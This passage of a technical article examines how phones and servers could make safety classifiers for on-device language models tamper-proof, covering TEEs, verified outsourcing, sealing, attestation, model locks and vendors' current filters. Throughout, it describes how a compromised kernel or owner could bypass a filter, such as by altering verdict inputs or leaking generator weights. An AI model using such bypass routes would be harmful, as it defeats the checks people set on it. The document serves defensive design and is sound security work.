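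The simulator doesn't reproduce caches or memory delays accurately, so instruction counts can't be converted into a slowdown in seconds, and the researchers call their figures preliminary. All the arithmetic ran on the simulated main processor. The researchers add that safety-critical uses need protection along the whole path, from the source of the input to the program that uses the result.

### What a much smaller classifier would probably cost

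None of these teams measured a safety classifier, so these estimates are inferred from their results. Fedorov and colleagues' classifier is 440 MB, about 5.5% the size of the Llama model in the cold-start test. If the times shrink in proportion, obtaining the memory would take 0.23 seconds, reading the weights another 0.23 and decrypting them 0.05. The total would be about half a second, plus the time to start the program, which depends less on the model's size.

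A phone could also avoid the cold start by keeping the classifier in the TEE permanently. An 8 GB model can't stay there because it would leave too little memory for everything else, but a phone maker might accept reserving 440 MB. Most of the remaining overhead would then come from handing the NPU over between the two systems, which accounted for 1.6 to 2.7% of TZ-LLM's time to first token when the weights were already in memory.

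The classifier might not need the NPU. It produced its first token within 2.5 seconds on a phone's main processor. Traditional TEEs would make it much slower because they give each trusted application only one thread, so Wang and colleagues had to add a way for a trusted application to use several processor cores at once. With a similar change, a classifier could run without any NPU driver in its trusted computing base.

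In a protected virtual machine like Moon and colleagues', the weights and the system image would leave about 55 MB of the 512 MB for working values. That is tight, and a device maker would probably allocate more memory. A simpler classifier that uses only the frequency of words and character sequences might fit in the 10 to 32 MB that TrustZone typically has. But Majhi and colleagues found that the classifiers of this kind they tested missed most unfamiliar attacks.

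### Running only part of the model inside

Before these systems made whole models practical, researchers often split the model, keeping the sensitive part in the TEE and running the rest outside, usually on a faster chip. DarkneTZ, for example, runs the first layers in the main system and the last ones in TrustZone. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) works with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model and trained for a particular task. It keeps in the TEE only the adapters that would help a thief most. The paper reports delays two to three times shorter than in earlier split designs, with a quarter of their TEE memory use.

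ShadowNet disguises a model's weights before sending them outside the TEE. Hardware outside the TEE multiplies by the disguised weights, and the TEE removes the effect of the disguise from the result. This is slow because data has to cross the TEE boundary repeatedly. When Moon and colleagues simulated ShadowNet on a small image model, the delay was 4.3 times as long as with their own system.

These designs can let an attacker falsify a filter's verdict. Suppose the last layer runs in the TEE and computes the score 3a + b from two numbers that arrive from outside, and the filter blocks anything above 5. For a forbidden answer, the layers outside the TEE produce a = 2 and b = 1, so the score is 7 and the filter blocks it. If the kernel changes a to 0 before it reaches the TEE, the score is 1 and the answer goes through, even though the weights 3 and 1 stay secret and the TEE computes the score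 correctly.

Disguising the weights makes the score harder to steer, but the TEE still needs a way to check the numbers that come back.

Checking the model's identity in the TEE and then running the model outside the TEE leaves a similar gap. *AttestLLM* (2025) looks for a hidden mark in the model's internal signals to establish that a device is running an authorised model. This can expose a substituted model, but if the main system then runs the classifier, a compromised kernel can still interfere with an individual verdict.

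### Checking arithmetic done outside

A TEE can check a matrix multiplication much faster than it can perform one. Most of a language model's arithmetic has the form y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and x is a list of numbers from the previous step. Freivalds' algorithm lets the TEE send this work to an untrusted NPU and detect almost any wrong answer.

All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field of p elements. Here that means whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. The TEE picks a list r of random numbers, keeps it secret and computes s = rW once, in advance. Each time the NPU returns a y, the TEE tests whether

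s · x = r · y

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If y is correct, both sides equal rWx, so the test always passes.

Suppose the NPU returns y + e, where the error e has at least one nonzero entry. The two sides then differ by r · e, so the test passes only if r · e = 0. At any position where e is nonzero, exactly one of the p possible values for r makes the sum zero, whatever the other random numbers are. An attacker who doesn't know r therefore gets a wrong answer through with probability at most 1/p.

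For example, if p = 101, W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x = (5, 6), the correct result is y = (17, 39). If the TEE picked r = (10, 7), then s = (31, 48).

| Returned y | s · x | r · y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 39), correct | 443, remainder 39 | 443, remainder 39 | Passes |
| (17, 40), wrong | 443, remainder 39 | 450, remainder 46 | Fails |
| (24, 29), wrong, chosen by someone who knows r | 443, remainder 39 | 443, remainder 39 | Passes |

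The last row shows why r has to stay secret. A real system would use a much larger p, such as 2³¹ − 1. A wrong answer would then pass less than once in two billion attempts, so someone who tried once a second would probably need decades to get one accepted.

For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, the NPU performs 4,194,304 multiplications. The TEE performs 2,048 for each side of the test, or 4,096 in total, which is 1,024 times fewer. The TEE also needs far less memory, since r and s together take up 16 KiB at four bytes per number, compared with 4 MiB for the matrix at one byte per weight. A classifier with 1.1 billion parameters, treated as a stack of such matrices, would need a little over 4 MB for all its checks. That would fit in a typical TrustZone partition, although the working values need room too.

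The TEE must verify the developer's signature on W when it computes s, to ensure that s comes from the genuine weights. Later changes to the copy outside the TEE don't matter, because they would produce a wrong y. Neither the NPU nor its driver has to be trusted for the result to be correct. Both can still read the prompt, so this method protects the verdict from malware but not the user's privacy.

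The test also requires exact arithmetic. Neural networks often use floating-point numbers, which chips round after each step, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. An NPU that computed correctly would then fail the test. Whole numbers avoid this problem, and Wu and colleagues' NPU already multiplies matrices of 8-bit whole numbers. But the NPU has to return the full sums before it rounds them for the next layer. With 8-bit values and 2,048 terms, no sum can exceed about 34 million in size, so a p of about 2 billion is more than large enough. The TEE must also reject any number outside the possible range, because adding p to a correct result wouldn't change its remainder.

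Between the multiplications, a language model applies nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero or rescaling a list of numbers. The test doesn't cover these steps, so they have to stay in the TEE. Multiplications of two changing quantities, as in the attention step that relates words to each other, also have to stay there unless the TEE uses a version of the test that works without preparing s in advance.

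Each of these steps crosses the boundary again. In Moon and colleagues' simulation, splitting the image model this way without disguising its weights took 1.43 times as long as running all of it in their virtual machine. A filter with public weights could also skip the disguise, but the checks would add to that time. If a TEE can take control of the NPU directly, doing so is therefore likely to be faster than outsourcing with checks. Outsourcing makes more sense on a device whose TEE is too small for the classifier or can't use the NPU.

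## What stops the generative model from running without its filter?

Any program that can read the generator's weights can run them without calling the classifier, so isolating the classifier is not enough, even if it classifies every text it receives correctly. The device also has to bind the two models together so that nobody can get an answer from the generator without a result from the classifier.

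### A single route to the generator

The simplest way to bind the generator to its filter is a system service. The operating system keeps the generator's weights where apps can't read them, and apps send their prompts to a service that runs the classifier and the generator in the right order. Secure boot can verify the service's code. This adds almost no overhead beyond the classifier itself, and it stops a malicious app from skipping the filter. But the protection relies on the operating system's file permissions, so someone with root access can copy the weights and run them in another program.

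Running the generative model and its filter in one TEE also keeps the weights away from root, because the main operating system never holds them. The prompt goes in, and only an approved answer or a stock refusal comes out.

When only the classifier is isolated, a compromised kernel can give it a harmless prompt and give the generator the real one. Running both models inside a single TEE also prevents this, because both receive the same copy of the prompt. Most of the overhead comes from the generator, which needs protected memory and probably the NPU. Wang and colleagues have already shown that an 8 GB model can run this way. Adding the classifier would take little more memory.

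On some devices, the two models may have to run in separate places, such as a protected virtual machine for the generator and TrustZone for the classifier. The verdict then travels through memory that the kernel controls, so it needs a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that only holders of a secret key can compute. The classifier could send the label s with the tag

t = MAC(k, n || Hash(x, y) || s)

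where k is a key it shares with the generator's virtual machine, n is a random number that the virtual machine chose for this request, x is the prompt and y is the answer. A small piece of code next to the generator, the gate, recomputes t and releases y only if the tags match and s is 1.

| What a compromised kernel tries | Why the gate withholds the answer |
|---|---|
| Change the label from 0 to 1 | The tag no longer matches |
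| Attach a "safe" verdict from another answer | The hash covers a different x and y |
| Reuse a verdict from before the classifier's last update | The number n belongs to an earlier request |
| Deliver no verdict | The gate has nothing to accept |

The tag helps only if the kernel can't read the generator's answer, y, before the gate releases it. If the generator writes y to ordinary memory, the kernel can read it there and ignore the filter's verdict.

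### Sealing the generator to its filter

None of these arrangements protects the generative model's weights file in storage, which the main operating system controls. Sealing protects the file by encrypting it so that only a given device in a given measured state can decrypt it. If that state includes the filter, a device whose filter is missing or altered can't decrypt the model.

The phone doesn't store the key. It computes the key whenever it needs it:

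key = KDF(device secret, measurement)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns secret and public inputs into a key that looks random to anyone without the secret. Each phone has a different device secret, and the measurement covers the classifier's weights, threshold, token list and calling code.

In a toy version, the secret and the measurement have two digits each, and the KDF joins them, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. With a secret of 41 and a measurement of 58, the key is 84. To encrypt a weight, the phone adds the key and keeps the last two digits, so a weight of 17 becomes 01. To decrypt it, the phone subtracts the key.

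| Situation | Input to the KDF | Key | Weight recovered from 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine classifier | 4158 | 84 | 17 |
| Edited classifier, measurement 63 | 4163 | 89 | 12 |
| Classifier removed, measurement 00 | 4100 | 26 | 75 |
| Same files on a phone with secret 36 | 3658 | 69 | 32 |

Only the first row gives the right weight. A real system would use a 256-bit secret and an encryption method with a built-in integrity check, so a wrong key would produce an error message.

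An attacker could try to remove the classifier and give the KDF the genuine measurement anyway. The phone therefore has to take the measurement, and put the secret out of reach, before any code the attacker controls can run. Android already has such a mechanism for firmware. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE) describes how the boot ROM reads a device secret, typically from fuses, and combines it with the measurement and configuration of the next stage. The result becomes that stage's secret, and the stage repeats the process for the one after it. Changing any stage's firmware image therefore changes the secrets of that stage and all later ones.

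The derivation also depends on the device's configuration. In the Android Open Source Project's DICE profile for vehicles, it uses the mode "Normal" only if the bootloader and the vehicle's own boot mode are both locked. If a phone maker did the same, an owner who unlocked the bootloader would lose access to the sealed generator.

#### Keeping the generator through an update

Approved updates also change the classifier's measurement, and therefore the key derived from it. Re-encrypting the generator, which is several gigabytes, after every update would be slow, so a phone can encrypt it once with a random 32-byte key and seal only that key. Before installing an update, the old software checks the new classifier's signature and reseals the random key for the new measurement.

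Alternatively, the phone can derive the sealing key from the developer's public key instead of the classifier's exact hash. Any classifier the developer has signed can then unlock the generator, including old, weak ones unless the phone also enforces a minimum version. According to Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm chips, Google's *Open Profile for DICE* suggests deriving two secrets at every stage, one for attestation and one for sealing. This is useful because an attestation should change with every update, while sealed data usually has to remain readable afterwards.

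#### Where the key goes

Sealing checks the filter only when the phone derives the key. If malware takes over the kernel later, the measurement is still correct, but the malware can copy any key in the kernel's memory. The phone should therefore give the key only to an isolated environment. OmniROM's *pVM DICE Chain* documents how Android extends the chain of secrets into protected virtual machines. A developer could put both models in such a machine and seal the generator to the machine's measurement.

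| Binding | Can another app skip the filter? | Can a compromised kernel skip it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System service | No | Yes, by copying the weights or altering the service | Little beyond the classifier |
| Both models in one TEE | No | Not unless it breaks the TEE | Protected memory and an NPU for the generator |
| Authenticated verdict | No | Not if the unreleased answer is out of its reach | Isolation for both models, and a shared key |
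| Sealing, with decryption in ordinary memory | No, if the system keeps the key from apps | Yes, once the phone has decrypted the weights | New sealing at each update |
| Sealing to a TEE that holds both models | No | Not unless it breaks the TEE | The costs of the TEE and of sealing |

### One leaked copy

Every row of that table assumes that the attacker has no other copy of the generator. The device secret differs between phones, but the decrypted weights are the same on all of them. If one person extracts the weights from one phone and publishes them, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the generator without a filter. The filters on other phones would stay intact and bound to their copies of the generator, but people who wanted unfiltered answers could use the published weights instead.

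Safety therefore depends on keeping the generator's weights secret, although the classifier's weights can still be public. Any attack that might leak the generator's weights now matters for safety, including the physical and side-channel attacks that Wang and colleagues exclude. (A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals something about the data.) An owner with laboratory equipment, who could otherwise bypass the filter on only one phone, can now leak the weights and let anyone run the model without it.

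*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) found that 602 apps, 41% of those with on-device models, included the models unencrypted, so anyone could get them by downloading and unpacking the app. One model appeared in 81 apps, so extracting it from one would have exposed it for all of them. Developers may protect their models better now, but better encryption can't secure a model that has already leaked.

The weights also have to reach the phone safely. Huang and colleagues describe Offline Model Guard, in which the developer checks the isolated environment by attestation, then sends it an encrypted model that only that environment decrypts. Without a step like this, an attacker could take the weights from the download and bypass the seal.

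Sealing a generator adds no protection if its weights are already public. Huang and colleagues mention that Google's Gemma 4 family includes two versions designed for phones. Anyone can download Gemma models, so if a phone maker sealed its copy, the phone's owner could download another and run it without the filter. A system service or a shared TEE still has some value because it prevents an app from skipping the filter by accident and ensures that the built-in assistant uses it.

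### Locks built into the model

Some researchers have tried to make a stolen copy useless by changing the model so that it works only with a secret. They designed these locks to protect intellectual property, but a lock on a generative model might also limit the damage from a leak.

#### MMGuard

*MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang) ties a model to the Android app that contains it. The tool takes a finished app and subtracts a key k from some of the model's weights, so a weight w is stored as w − k. When the app runs the model, it generates k from a secret signature and adds it back. Someone who copies only the model file gets the wrong weights. The key therefore checks that the model is running in its own app, while the hash check at start-up checks that the app has the right model.

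The tool made start-up take 50 to 69% longer on five image classifiers, but added at most 16 milliseconds (3%) to each later use. It worked on 37 of 58 real apps without extra information from developers, though Huang and colleagues give the total as 43. The tool uses the hash function MD5. People can deliberately create two files with the same MD5 hash, so a new version should use SHA-256.

If a developer applied MMGuard to a safety classifier, the app would detect an altered weights file, but nothing would force the app to call the classifier. The developer could bind the two models by computing the generator's k from the classifier's hash. But k would be the same every time, so an attacker could record it once and then delete the classifier. The code that generates k also runs in the app, where the device's owner can rewrite it.

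#### NNSplitter

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) makes a model useless without a few secret weights. It trains a search program to find the parts of a network where small changes do the most damage. It alters only weights that were close to one constant, c, so the TEE can store the positions of the altered weights and a single value for all of them, or 301 numbers for 300 altered weights. Most of the arithmetic runs outside the TEE, and the TEE corrects the results that the altered weights affect.

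Changing 275 weights reduced one image classifier's accuracy to chance level, but a thief can repair some of the damage with more training. Retraining another network on a tenth of the original training data raised its accuracy from 11% to 49%. Its accuracy had been 92% before its weights were changed.

To protect a safety filter, the developer would have to apply the method to the generator, not the classifier. The TEE could then withhold its corrections until the classifier had approved the prompt. Enforcing a check on the answer would be harder, because the generator would write the answer in ordinary memory while receiving the corrections. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, the largest with 28 million weights, so it isn't clear how well the method would prevent an attacker from repairing a language model. Huang and colleagues object more generally that hidden weights have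 to combine with the rest of the model during normal use, which can expose enough information for an attacker to recover them.

#### Logic-locked accelerators

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts a secret key in the chip that runs the model. A language model is a stack of blocks, and a few unusually large values in some early blocks have a disproportionate effect on its output. LLA rearranges the weights in one of these blocks so that its intermediate values come out in the wrong order. A small network of switches in the chip puts them back in order, and the key sets the switches.

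For a group of 16 values, this network has 56 switches with one key bit each, or 3.5 bits per value. Protecting 2,048 values therefore takes 7,168 key bits and adds less than 0.1% to the computation. LLA also mixes the values mathematically before shuffling them. Without this step, an attacker could find the few important values and ignore the rest.

Li and colleagues tested four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all four were unusable without the right key. They then gave automated attacks two hours to find the key. The attacks restored at most 86% of the protected values to their original positions when there were 256 values, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. These tests ran on an ordinary workstation, so they measured the lock's effect on the models, not the security of a manufactured chip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lock works less well on very small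 models, which lack the unusually large values, and that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the locked block.

LLA protects a generator from use on other hardware, but a phone's owner already has the right chip, and the lock doesn't make that chip run a classifier. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't run an unauthorised model on the accelerator. A chip maker could combine the lock with sealing by deriving the switch settings from the classifier's measurement, but nobody appears to have tried this.

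| Scheme | What unlocks the model | Models tested | Cost | Does it enforce a filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMGuard | A key that the app generates | Five image classifiers | Up to 16 ms per use, after a slower start | No, though it detects an altered model file |
| NNSplitter | Secret weights in a TEE | Image classifiers | 96 to 876 weights to hide | No |
| LLA | A key in the accelerator | Four language models | Under 0.1% more computation with 7,168 key bits | No |

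#### Fingerprints of ordinary hardware

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) explores locks that need no special chip. The soft locks make a model slow or inaccurate on hardware that lacks certain features. The hard locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint of the authorised hardware, such as the number of clock cycles its graphics chip needs for a series of additions.

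The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so a computer can try them all. Some graphics cards also have the same fingerprint. A physical unclonable function (PUF), which reads tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory cells, gives enough randomness for standard encryption.

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their mechanisms provides security by itself, and their analysis excludes attackers with physical access to the authorised device. A phone's owner has that access, so the mechanisms can't make the owner use the filter, though they could make a leaked generative model less convenient to run on other devices.

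### What failing closed costs

Denial of service, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their threat model, may be the easiest attack on a filter. Without breaking the TEE, a compromised kernel can deny memory to the classifier, leave its NPU job waiting forever or delete its weights file. If the generator keeps producing output when the classifier can't run, the attacker has bypassed the filter.

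If the binding fails closed, the same attack only disables the assistant. A hostile owner gains nothing from that. Malware can still do it as sabotage, which could be serious for someone who relies on the assistant to translate or to describe what is on the screen.

Ordinary faults have the same effect as attacks. If someone sends 50 prompts a day and the classifier misses its deadline on 1% of them because the phone is busy, that person would lose an answer every other day, even if all the text was harmless. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the total is about one lost answer a day. A longer deadline would reduce the number of missed deadlines but make people wait. The app can at least show a different message when the check doesn't finish, so the user knows to try again.

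A developer can make such failures rarer by reserving memory for the classifier, as a locked region does, or by keeping a smaller classifier as a backup. The backup has to be good enough to rely on, because an attacker who can starve the main classifier of memory can choose when the phone uses the weaker one.

Sealing can make the generator unavailable for longer. If a storage fault damages the classifier, its measurement changes and the generator won't open until the phone gets a new copy of the classifier. That could take days on a phone with no connection, so the maker should keep a spare copy on the device.

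The system can also limit how much stops. KNOX, a monitor that Duddu and colleagues built for AI agents on servers, doesn't carry out an action if it can't produce the evidence for that action. It records the stop, and when a job involves several agents, only the affected one halts.

### Remote attestation, step by step

With sealing, the phone compares the filter with an expected value, whereas in remote attestation a distant server makes the comparison and determines the response.

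1. The server sends the phone a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. A trusted part of the phone collects the measurements that the phone recorded as it loaded its software, including those of the generator and the classifier.
3. The trusted part signs the nonce and the measurements with a key that it never reveals.
4. The server verifies the signature, using certificates that lead back to the phone's maker, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. An old report would contain a different nonce.
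5. The server compares each measurement with the values it expects for approved releases.
6. If everything matches, the server sends something the phone needs, such as the key to the generator. Otherwise it refuses.

Without the last step, the server would learn that the filter was missing but the generator would still run.

The signed report should also include a public key that the isolated environment created, so that the server can encrypt its reply for that environment alone. Otherwise an owner could let an unmodified phone answer the server and then use the reply on a modified one.

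Android's DICE chain can supply such reports. Each stage signs a certificate containing the next stage's measurement and start-up mode. The Android Open Source Project's *Applications of DICE* says that this moves the basis of trust from the TEE to the smallest possible part of the device, usually the chip itself.

#### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a genuine device loaded particular software, but not that the classifier works well. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their server-side scheme as proof of safety.

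The attestation report also covers only what the device measured. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the attested program sent requests to Llama Guard 3 through an outside service. The measurement covered the program's code but not the model, so the user had to trust the service to run the right one. A phone would have the same problem if it measured the filter's program but not its weights or threshold.

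A valid report also doesn't show that the software is still unchanged. Malware that alters the classifier in memory after the measurement doesn't change the recorded values. A server can request reports more often, but this doesn't help if the phone measures its software only when the software loads. Jin and colleagues also warn that the agent, which the TEE doesn't measure, might exploit a flaw in the attested program to run its own commands and bypass the filter. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions, with no executable code.

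Frequent attestation adds little delay. In Jin and colleagues' tests, each signed report took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. But the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small one without a TEE, because the whole program had to stay in memory.

#### Phones that are offline

An offline phone can't receive a nonce or a decision. The developer could require attestation only when the phone first downloads the generator and rely on sealing afterwards. The phone would then work offline indefinitely, with whatever filter it had at the time of the download.

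The developer could instead issue a key that expires after, say, 30 days. The phone would have to connect at least that often, and the server could check that the filter is current before renewing the key. The isolated environment would need a clock that the owner can't set back. People who stay offline longer than that would lose the assistant, although offline use is one of the main reasons for having the model on the phone.

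#### Tracking

Attestation can also identify the phone. DICE gives each device a unique cryptographic identity. If a phone signs every report with the same key, two companies that compare their records can tell they dealt with the same phone, even if its owner used different names. The software versions listed in the report may also help identify the phone.

To keep attestation reports from identifying a phone, an intermediary can check the phone's permanent identity and issue short-lived keys that don't reveal it. The intermediary could still record which keys it gave to which phone. Another option is a group signature, which proves that some genuine device signed the report without showing which one. This makes it harder to exclude a single phone whose key an attacker has extracted. People also disagree about whether anyone should have to attest their own device at all.

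### An attested monitor on a server

KNOX shows how much evidence an attested filter can produce on hardware more powerful than a phone's. It runs on a server with Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, which extends the isolation to the model's arithmetic. Duddu and colleagues built it so that regulators could examine an AI agent without trusting the company that runs it.

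For every action, the monitor records what the agent proposed and whether it allowed it. Each record i has a hash mᵢ and a sequence number seqᵢ, and the monitor links them in a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ || seqᵢ || mᵢ)

If someone deletes, edits or reorders a record, the last value in the chain changes. The hardware signs that value once for the whole run, which takes about 4 milliseconds. The records also contain a hash of each model's weights, including those of the model that checks whether actions comply with privacy law, so a regulator can verify that the agreed model was used for this.

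KNOX's overhead of less than 1% does not include the overhead of the isolation itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

The checks against fixed lists stopped every unauthorised tool call in the tests. The judge was less reliable. It blocked 82 to 100% of the disclosures that broke the rules and allowed 90 to 96% of those that didn't, depending on which of three models acted as the agent. Duddu and colleagues say the same design could screen an ordinary chatbot by having a judge check each prompt and answer, but they don't report testing this.

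KNOX also relies on restrictions that a launch measurement doesn't cover. Its monitor can't detect requests that a tool makes directly to the operating system, so KNOX adds operating-system restrictions for every prompt. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the unauthorised requests, and the monitor and restrictions together stopped all of them. But the hardware's signed report covers the virtual machine as it started and doesn't directly show that KNOX later installed the restrictions. Duddu and colleagues propose adding them to a measurement register.

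They exclude physical attacks, though they note that researchers have recently extracted secrets from such servers by inserting equipment between the processor and its memory. On a phone, the same exclusion would leave out attacks by an owner who opens the case.

KNOX's method of controlling tools would carry over to a phone, even though its hardware wouldn't. Its agents use models whose weights are public, so KNOX can't rely on keeping the generator secret. Instead, it allows tools to run only through the monitor. A phone could keep the key that authorises payments in its TEE and use it only after the classifier has approved the payment. Malware could still run a copy of the generator without a filter, but that copy couldn't spend the owner's money. This approach works for actions that need something only the TEE holds. It can't block text, which a person can read as soon as any copy of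 the generator produces it.

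## What do phones and laptops protect today?

Apple, Google and Microsoft each include a language model with a safety filter in their operating systems. The developer documents discussed here describe no boot check, isolated environment or attestation report that covers the filter. Apps reach the model through an operating system interface. This arrangement resembles the system service described above, which stops an ordinary app from skipping the filter but doesn't stop someone with root access.

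Phones and laptops have secure boot, and many have a TEE, but the safety filter doesn't necessarily use either. For example, a phone with the isolated operating system described in the Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* can store its payment keys there while running its language model and filter under Android.

### Apple's Foundation Models framework

Apple's framework gives apps access to a language model of about 3 billion parameters that comes with iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for developers, describes guardrails that Apple trained to check everything that goes into the model, including the app's instructions and tool calls. The guardrails also check the model's output, so they can still block the response to a prompt that passed the first check. When they block something, the app receives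 an error and has to explain it to the user.

An app's developer can relax this filter. Apple's current reference page, *SystemLanguageModel*, describes a guardrail setting that the developer chooses when creating the model session. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee recommended the permissive setting "to turn the guardrails off" for tasks such as summarising news. However, a developer testing iOS 27 reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the permissive setting worked for plain text, but that the default guardrails stayed on when the app asked for structured data.

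The generator can also refuse prompts itself. In *Model-level refusal regression on iOS 27 beta for health app prompts*, a developer using the permissive setting found that the generator still refused prompts that the classifier had passed. This refusal comes from the generator's training, so switching off the classifier doesn't remove it.

Error messages reveal more about the filter than Apple's documents do. *Reply to Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors* (2025) includes a developer's log from Apple's device simulator, in which the framework reported unsafe content because it couldn't find a model with "instruct_300m.safety" in its name. The name suggests a separate classifier with about 300 million parameters, a tenth of the generator's size. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 150 MB, so size alone wouldn't keep it out of an isolated environment like the ones researchers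 have built.

In the log, the framework rejected the request instead of answering without a check, which also suggests that Apple's filter fails closed, at least when its weights are missing. Azish likewise warns in the June 2026 guide *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* that missing model files can make harmless prompts look unsafe.

Apple's filter may include written rules as well as a classifier. *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions*, a blog post from August 2024, collects reports of readable prompt files in the system folders of a test version of macOS. Willison (2024), a programmer, expected the image safety filter among those prompts to be easy to trick. The blogger cautioned that the files might be part of the development process and have no effect on a user's device. On the forum Hacker News, trebligdivad described a published Apple rule file that contained both rules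 about avoiding death and rules for capitalising Apple's brand names. If the filter uses such files, a boot check would have to cover them too.

Apple may also update the filter separately from the generator. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that, around the release of 26.5, the guardrails had started rejecting requests they used to accept. Apple lists three versions of the generator, for system releases 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4, and 27.0, so no new version came with 26.5. A separate filter update would explain the change, but one developer's report is weak evidence.

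We don't know whether secure boot covers the filter. An iPhone's bootloader checks every byte of the system volume, which would protect a classifier stored there. But the filter may be downloaded separately. The framework can report that the generator isn't ready because it is still downloading, and the missing safety model in the log came from the same kind of catalogue as the generator. Files downloaded after the system image need a separate check. Apple may well sign them, but neither the talk nor the reference page describes this.

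It is also unclear where the code that acts on the verdict runs. A malicious app can't change that code if it runs in a separate system process, but if it runs as part of the app, the app's developer might be able to change it, even on an iPhone without root access.

### Google's AICore and Gemini Nano

Android apps use Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, through a system service called AICore. In *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, Zhang and Couque (2024) describe three layers of protection. Google trains the model to be safe, adds safety data when it trains adapters for particular apps, and filters the prompt and the result before the app receives anything. Their diagram places the filters, the weights and the program that runs them inside the service, so an ordinary app has no copy of the filters to alter.

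AICore follows the rules of Private Compute Core, which Google introduced in 2021 to keep personal data private. AICore can communicate with only a few other system packages and has no direct access to the internet. A separate, open-source app downloads its models. AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of prompts or answers afterwards.

These rules protect confidentiality, mainly the user's. They would stop a filter from leaking a prompt, but an altered filter could follow all of them and still approve everything. Zhang and Couque call the environment a secure sandbox and don't mention a TEE.

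AICore can request models over the network, so Android's check of the system partition may not cover the filter. AICore probably verifies a signature on each download, but Zhang and Couque don't describe such a check. They also don't explain what AICore does if a filter crashes, or whether apps can relax the filters, as they can on Apple's devices. Their post is two years old, so Google may have changed some of this.

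### Microsoft's content moderation on Windows

Phi Silica is a small language model that Microsoft originally designed for Copilot+ PCs, which have a fast NPU. According to Microsoft, it now also runs on other Windows PCs with a suitable graphics chip. Its filter came later than the model itself, and *Phi Silica in the Windows App SDK*, a Microsoft page from November 2024, described content moderation as still in development.

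The filter sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and gives it a severity level in each. Microsoft applies it by default to every call to Windows' generative models. The calling app can set the highest severity it will accept in each category, separately for prompts and answers. The "low" setting allows levels 0 and 1, and "medium", the default, allows levels 0 to 3. Microsoft also lists level 3 as blocked, so the exact boundary isn't clear. The "high" setting, which would allow more, isn't available.

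Developers can make Microsoft's filter stricter or more lenient, but it blocks content of the highest severity at every setting. This limit works only if the app can't change or bypass the code that enforces it, and Microsoft doesn't state where that code runs. Microsoft also advises developers to "always enable" moderation in apps for the public, which suggests that they can turn it off, though Microsoft doesn't document a way to do so.

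Microsoft writes that Phi Silica runs in "the trusted environment of the operating system". In context, this means the model runs inside Windows instead of behind a network address. It doesn't mean that the model or the filter runs in a TEE, or in one of the enclaves that Windows offers to programs. Microsoft also says that the models on Copilot+ PCs run continuously in the background, so even if Windows checks a model when loading it, malware in the kernel may have a long time to alter the copy in memory.

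Windows Update automatically updates Phi Silica, most recently in August 2026 according to Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026). Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* (2026) examines Microsoft's full list of AI components for Copilot+ PCs but names no content filter, so the filter may be part of Phi Silica's package or of Windows itself. Either way, Windows' secure boot doesn't cover a classifier's weights unless Microsoft has added a check for them.

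Owners can block individual apps from using the local models, and on PCs that run Phi Silica on a graphics chip, they can remove Phi Silica completely. Both controls cut off access to the model, so neither gives anyone unfiltered answers.

### Classifiers for received and captured images

Some phone filters check images instead of the output of a generative model. Android System SafetyCore, which Google delivers as a separate system component, lets apps such as Google Messages detect nudity in pictures that people send or receive. HarmBlock, from the child-safety company SafeToNet, looks for harmful sexual images on the screen, in the camera and among stored files. Both show how a company can put a classifier on many phones.

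SafeToNet's *How HarmBlock Works* (July 2026) reports that the company shrank the model from about 80 MB to under 40 MB, close to the amount of memory TrustZone typically has. On the main processor of a cheaper phone, the model takes about 92 milliseconds per image, and the whole process from capture to decision takes about 185 milliseconds. On SafeToNet's own benchmark, HarmBlock caught 92.78% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 0.54% of the harmless ones.

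SafeToNet's HarmBlock returns a classification, and the phone or app around it determines the response. A phone maker that installs HarmBlock would therefore have to protect its own response code as well as the classifier. HarmBlock also averages its results over several frames so one blurry frame doesn't interrupt the child. Those running averages have to stay writable, so a locked memory region couldn't protect them.

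The company says it has controls against copying and modifying the model. It also says it limits access to confidence scores because an attacker could use them to find images that pass the filter. It doesn't specify the controls, so outsiders can't tell whether they rely on hardware or on code that root access would defeat.

### What ByteDance claims for the Doubao phone

ByteDance makes the strongest claims about hardware. On 1 December 2025 it launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone developed with ZTE, the owner of the Nubia brand, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). The phone's assistant uses ByteDance's Doubao models and can operate other apps. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates ByteDance's security whitepaper for the phone into English and adds its own commentary. Phala sells computing services based on TEEs.

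In the translated whitepaper, ByteDance describes these steps for the models on the phone:

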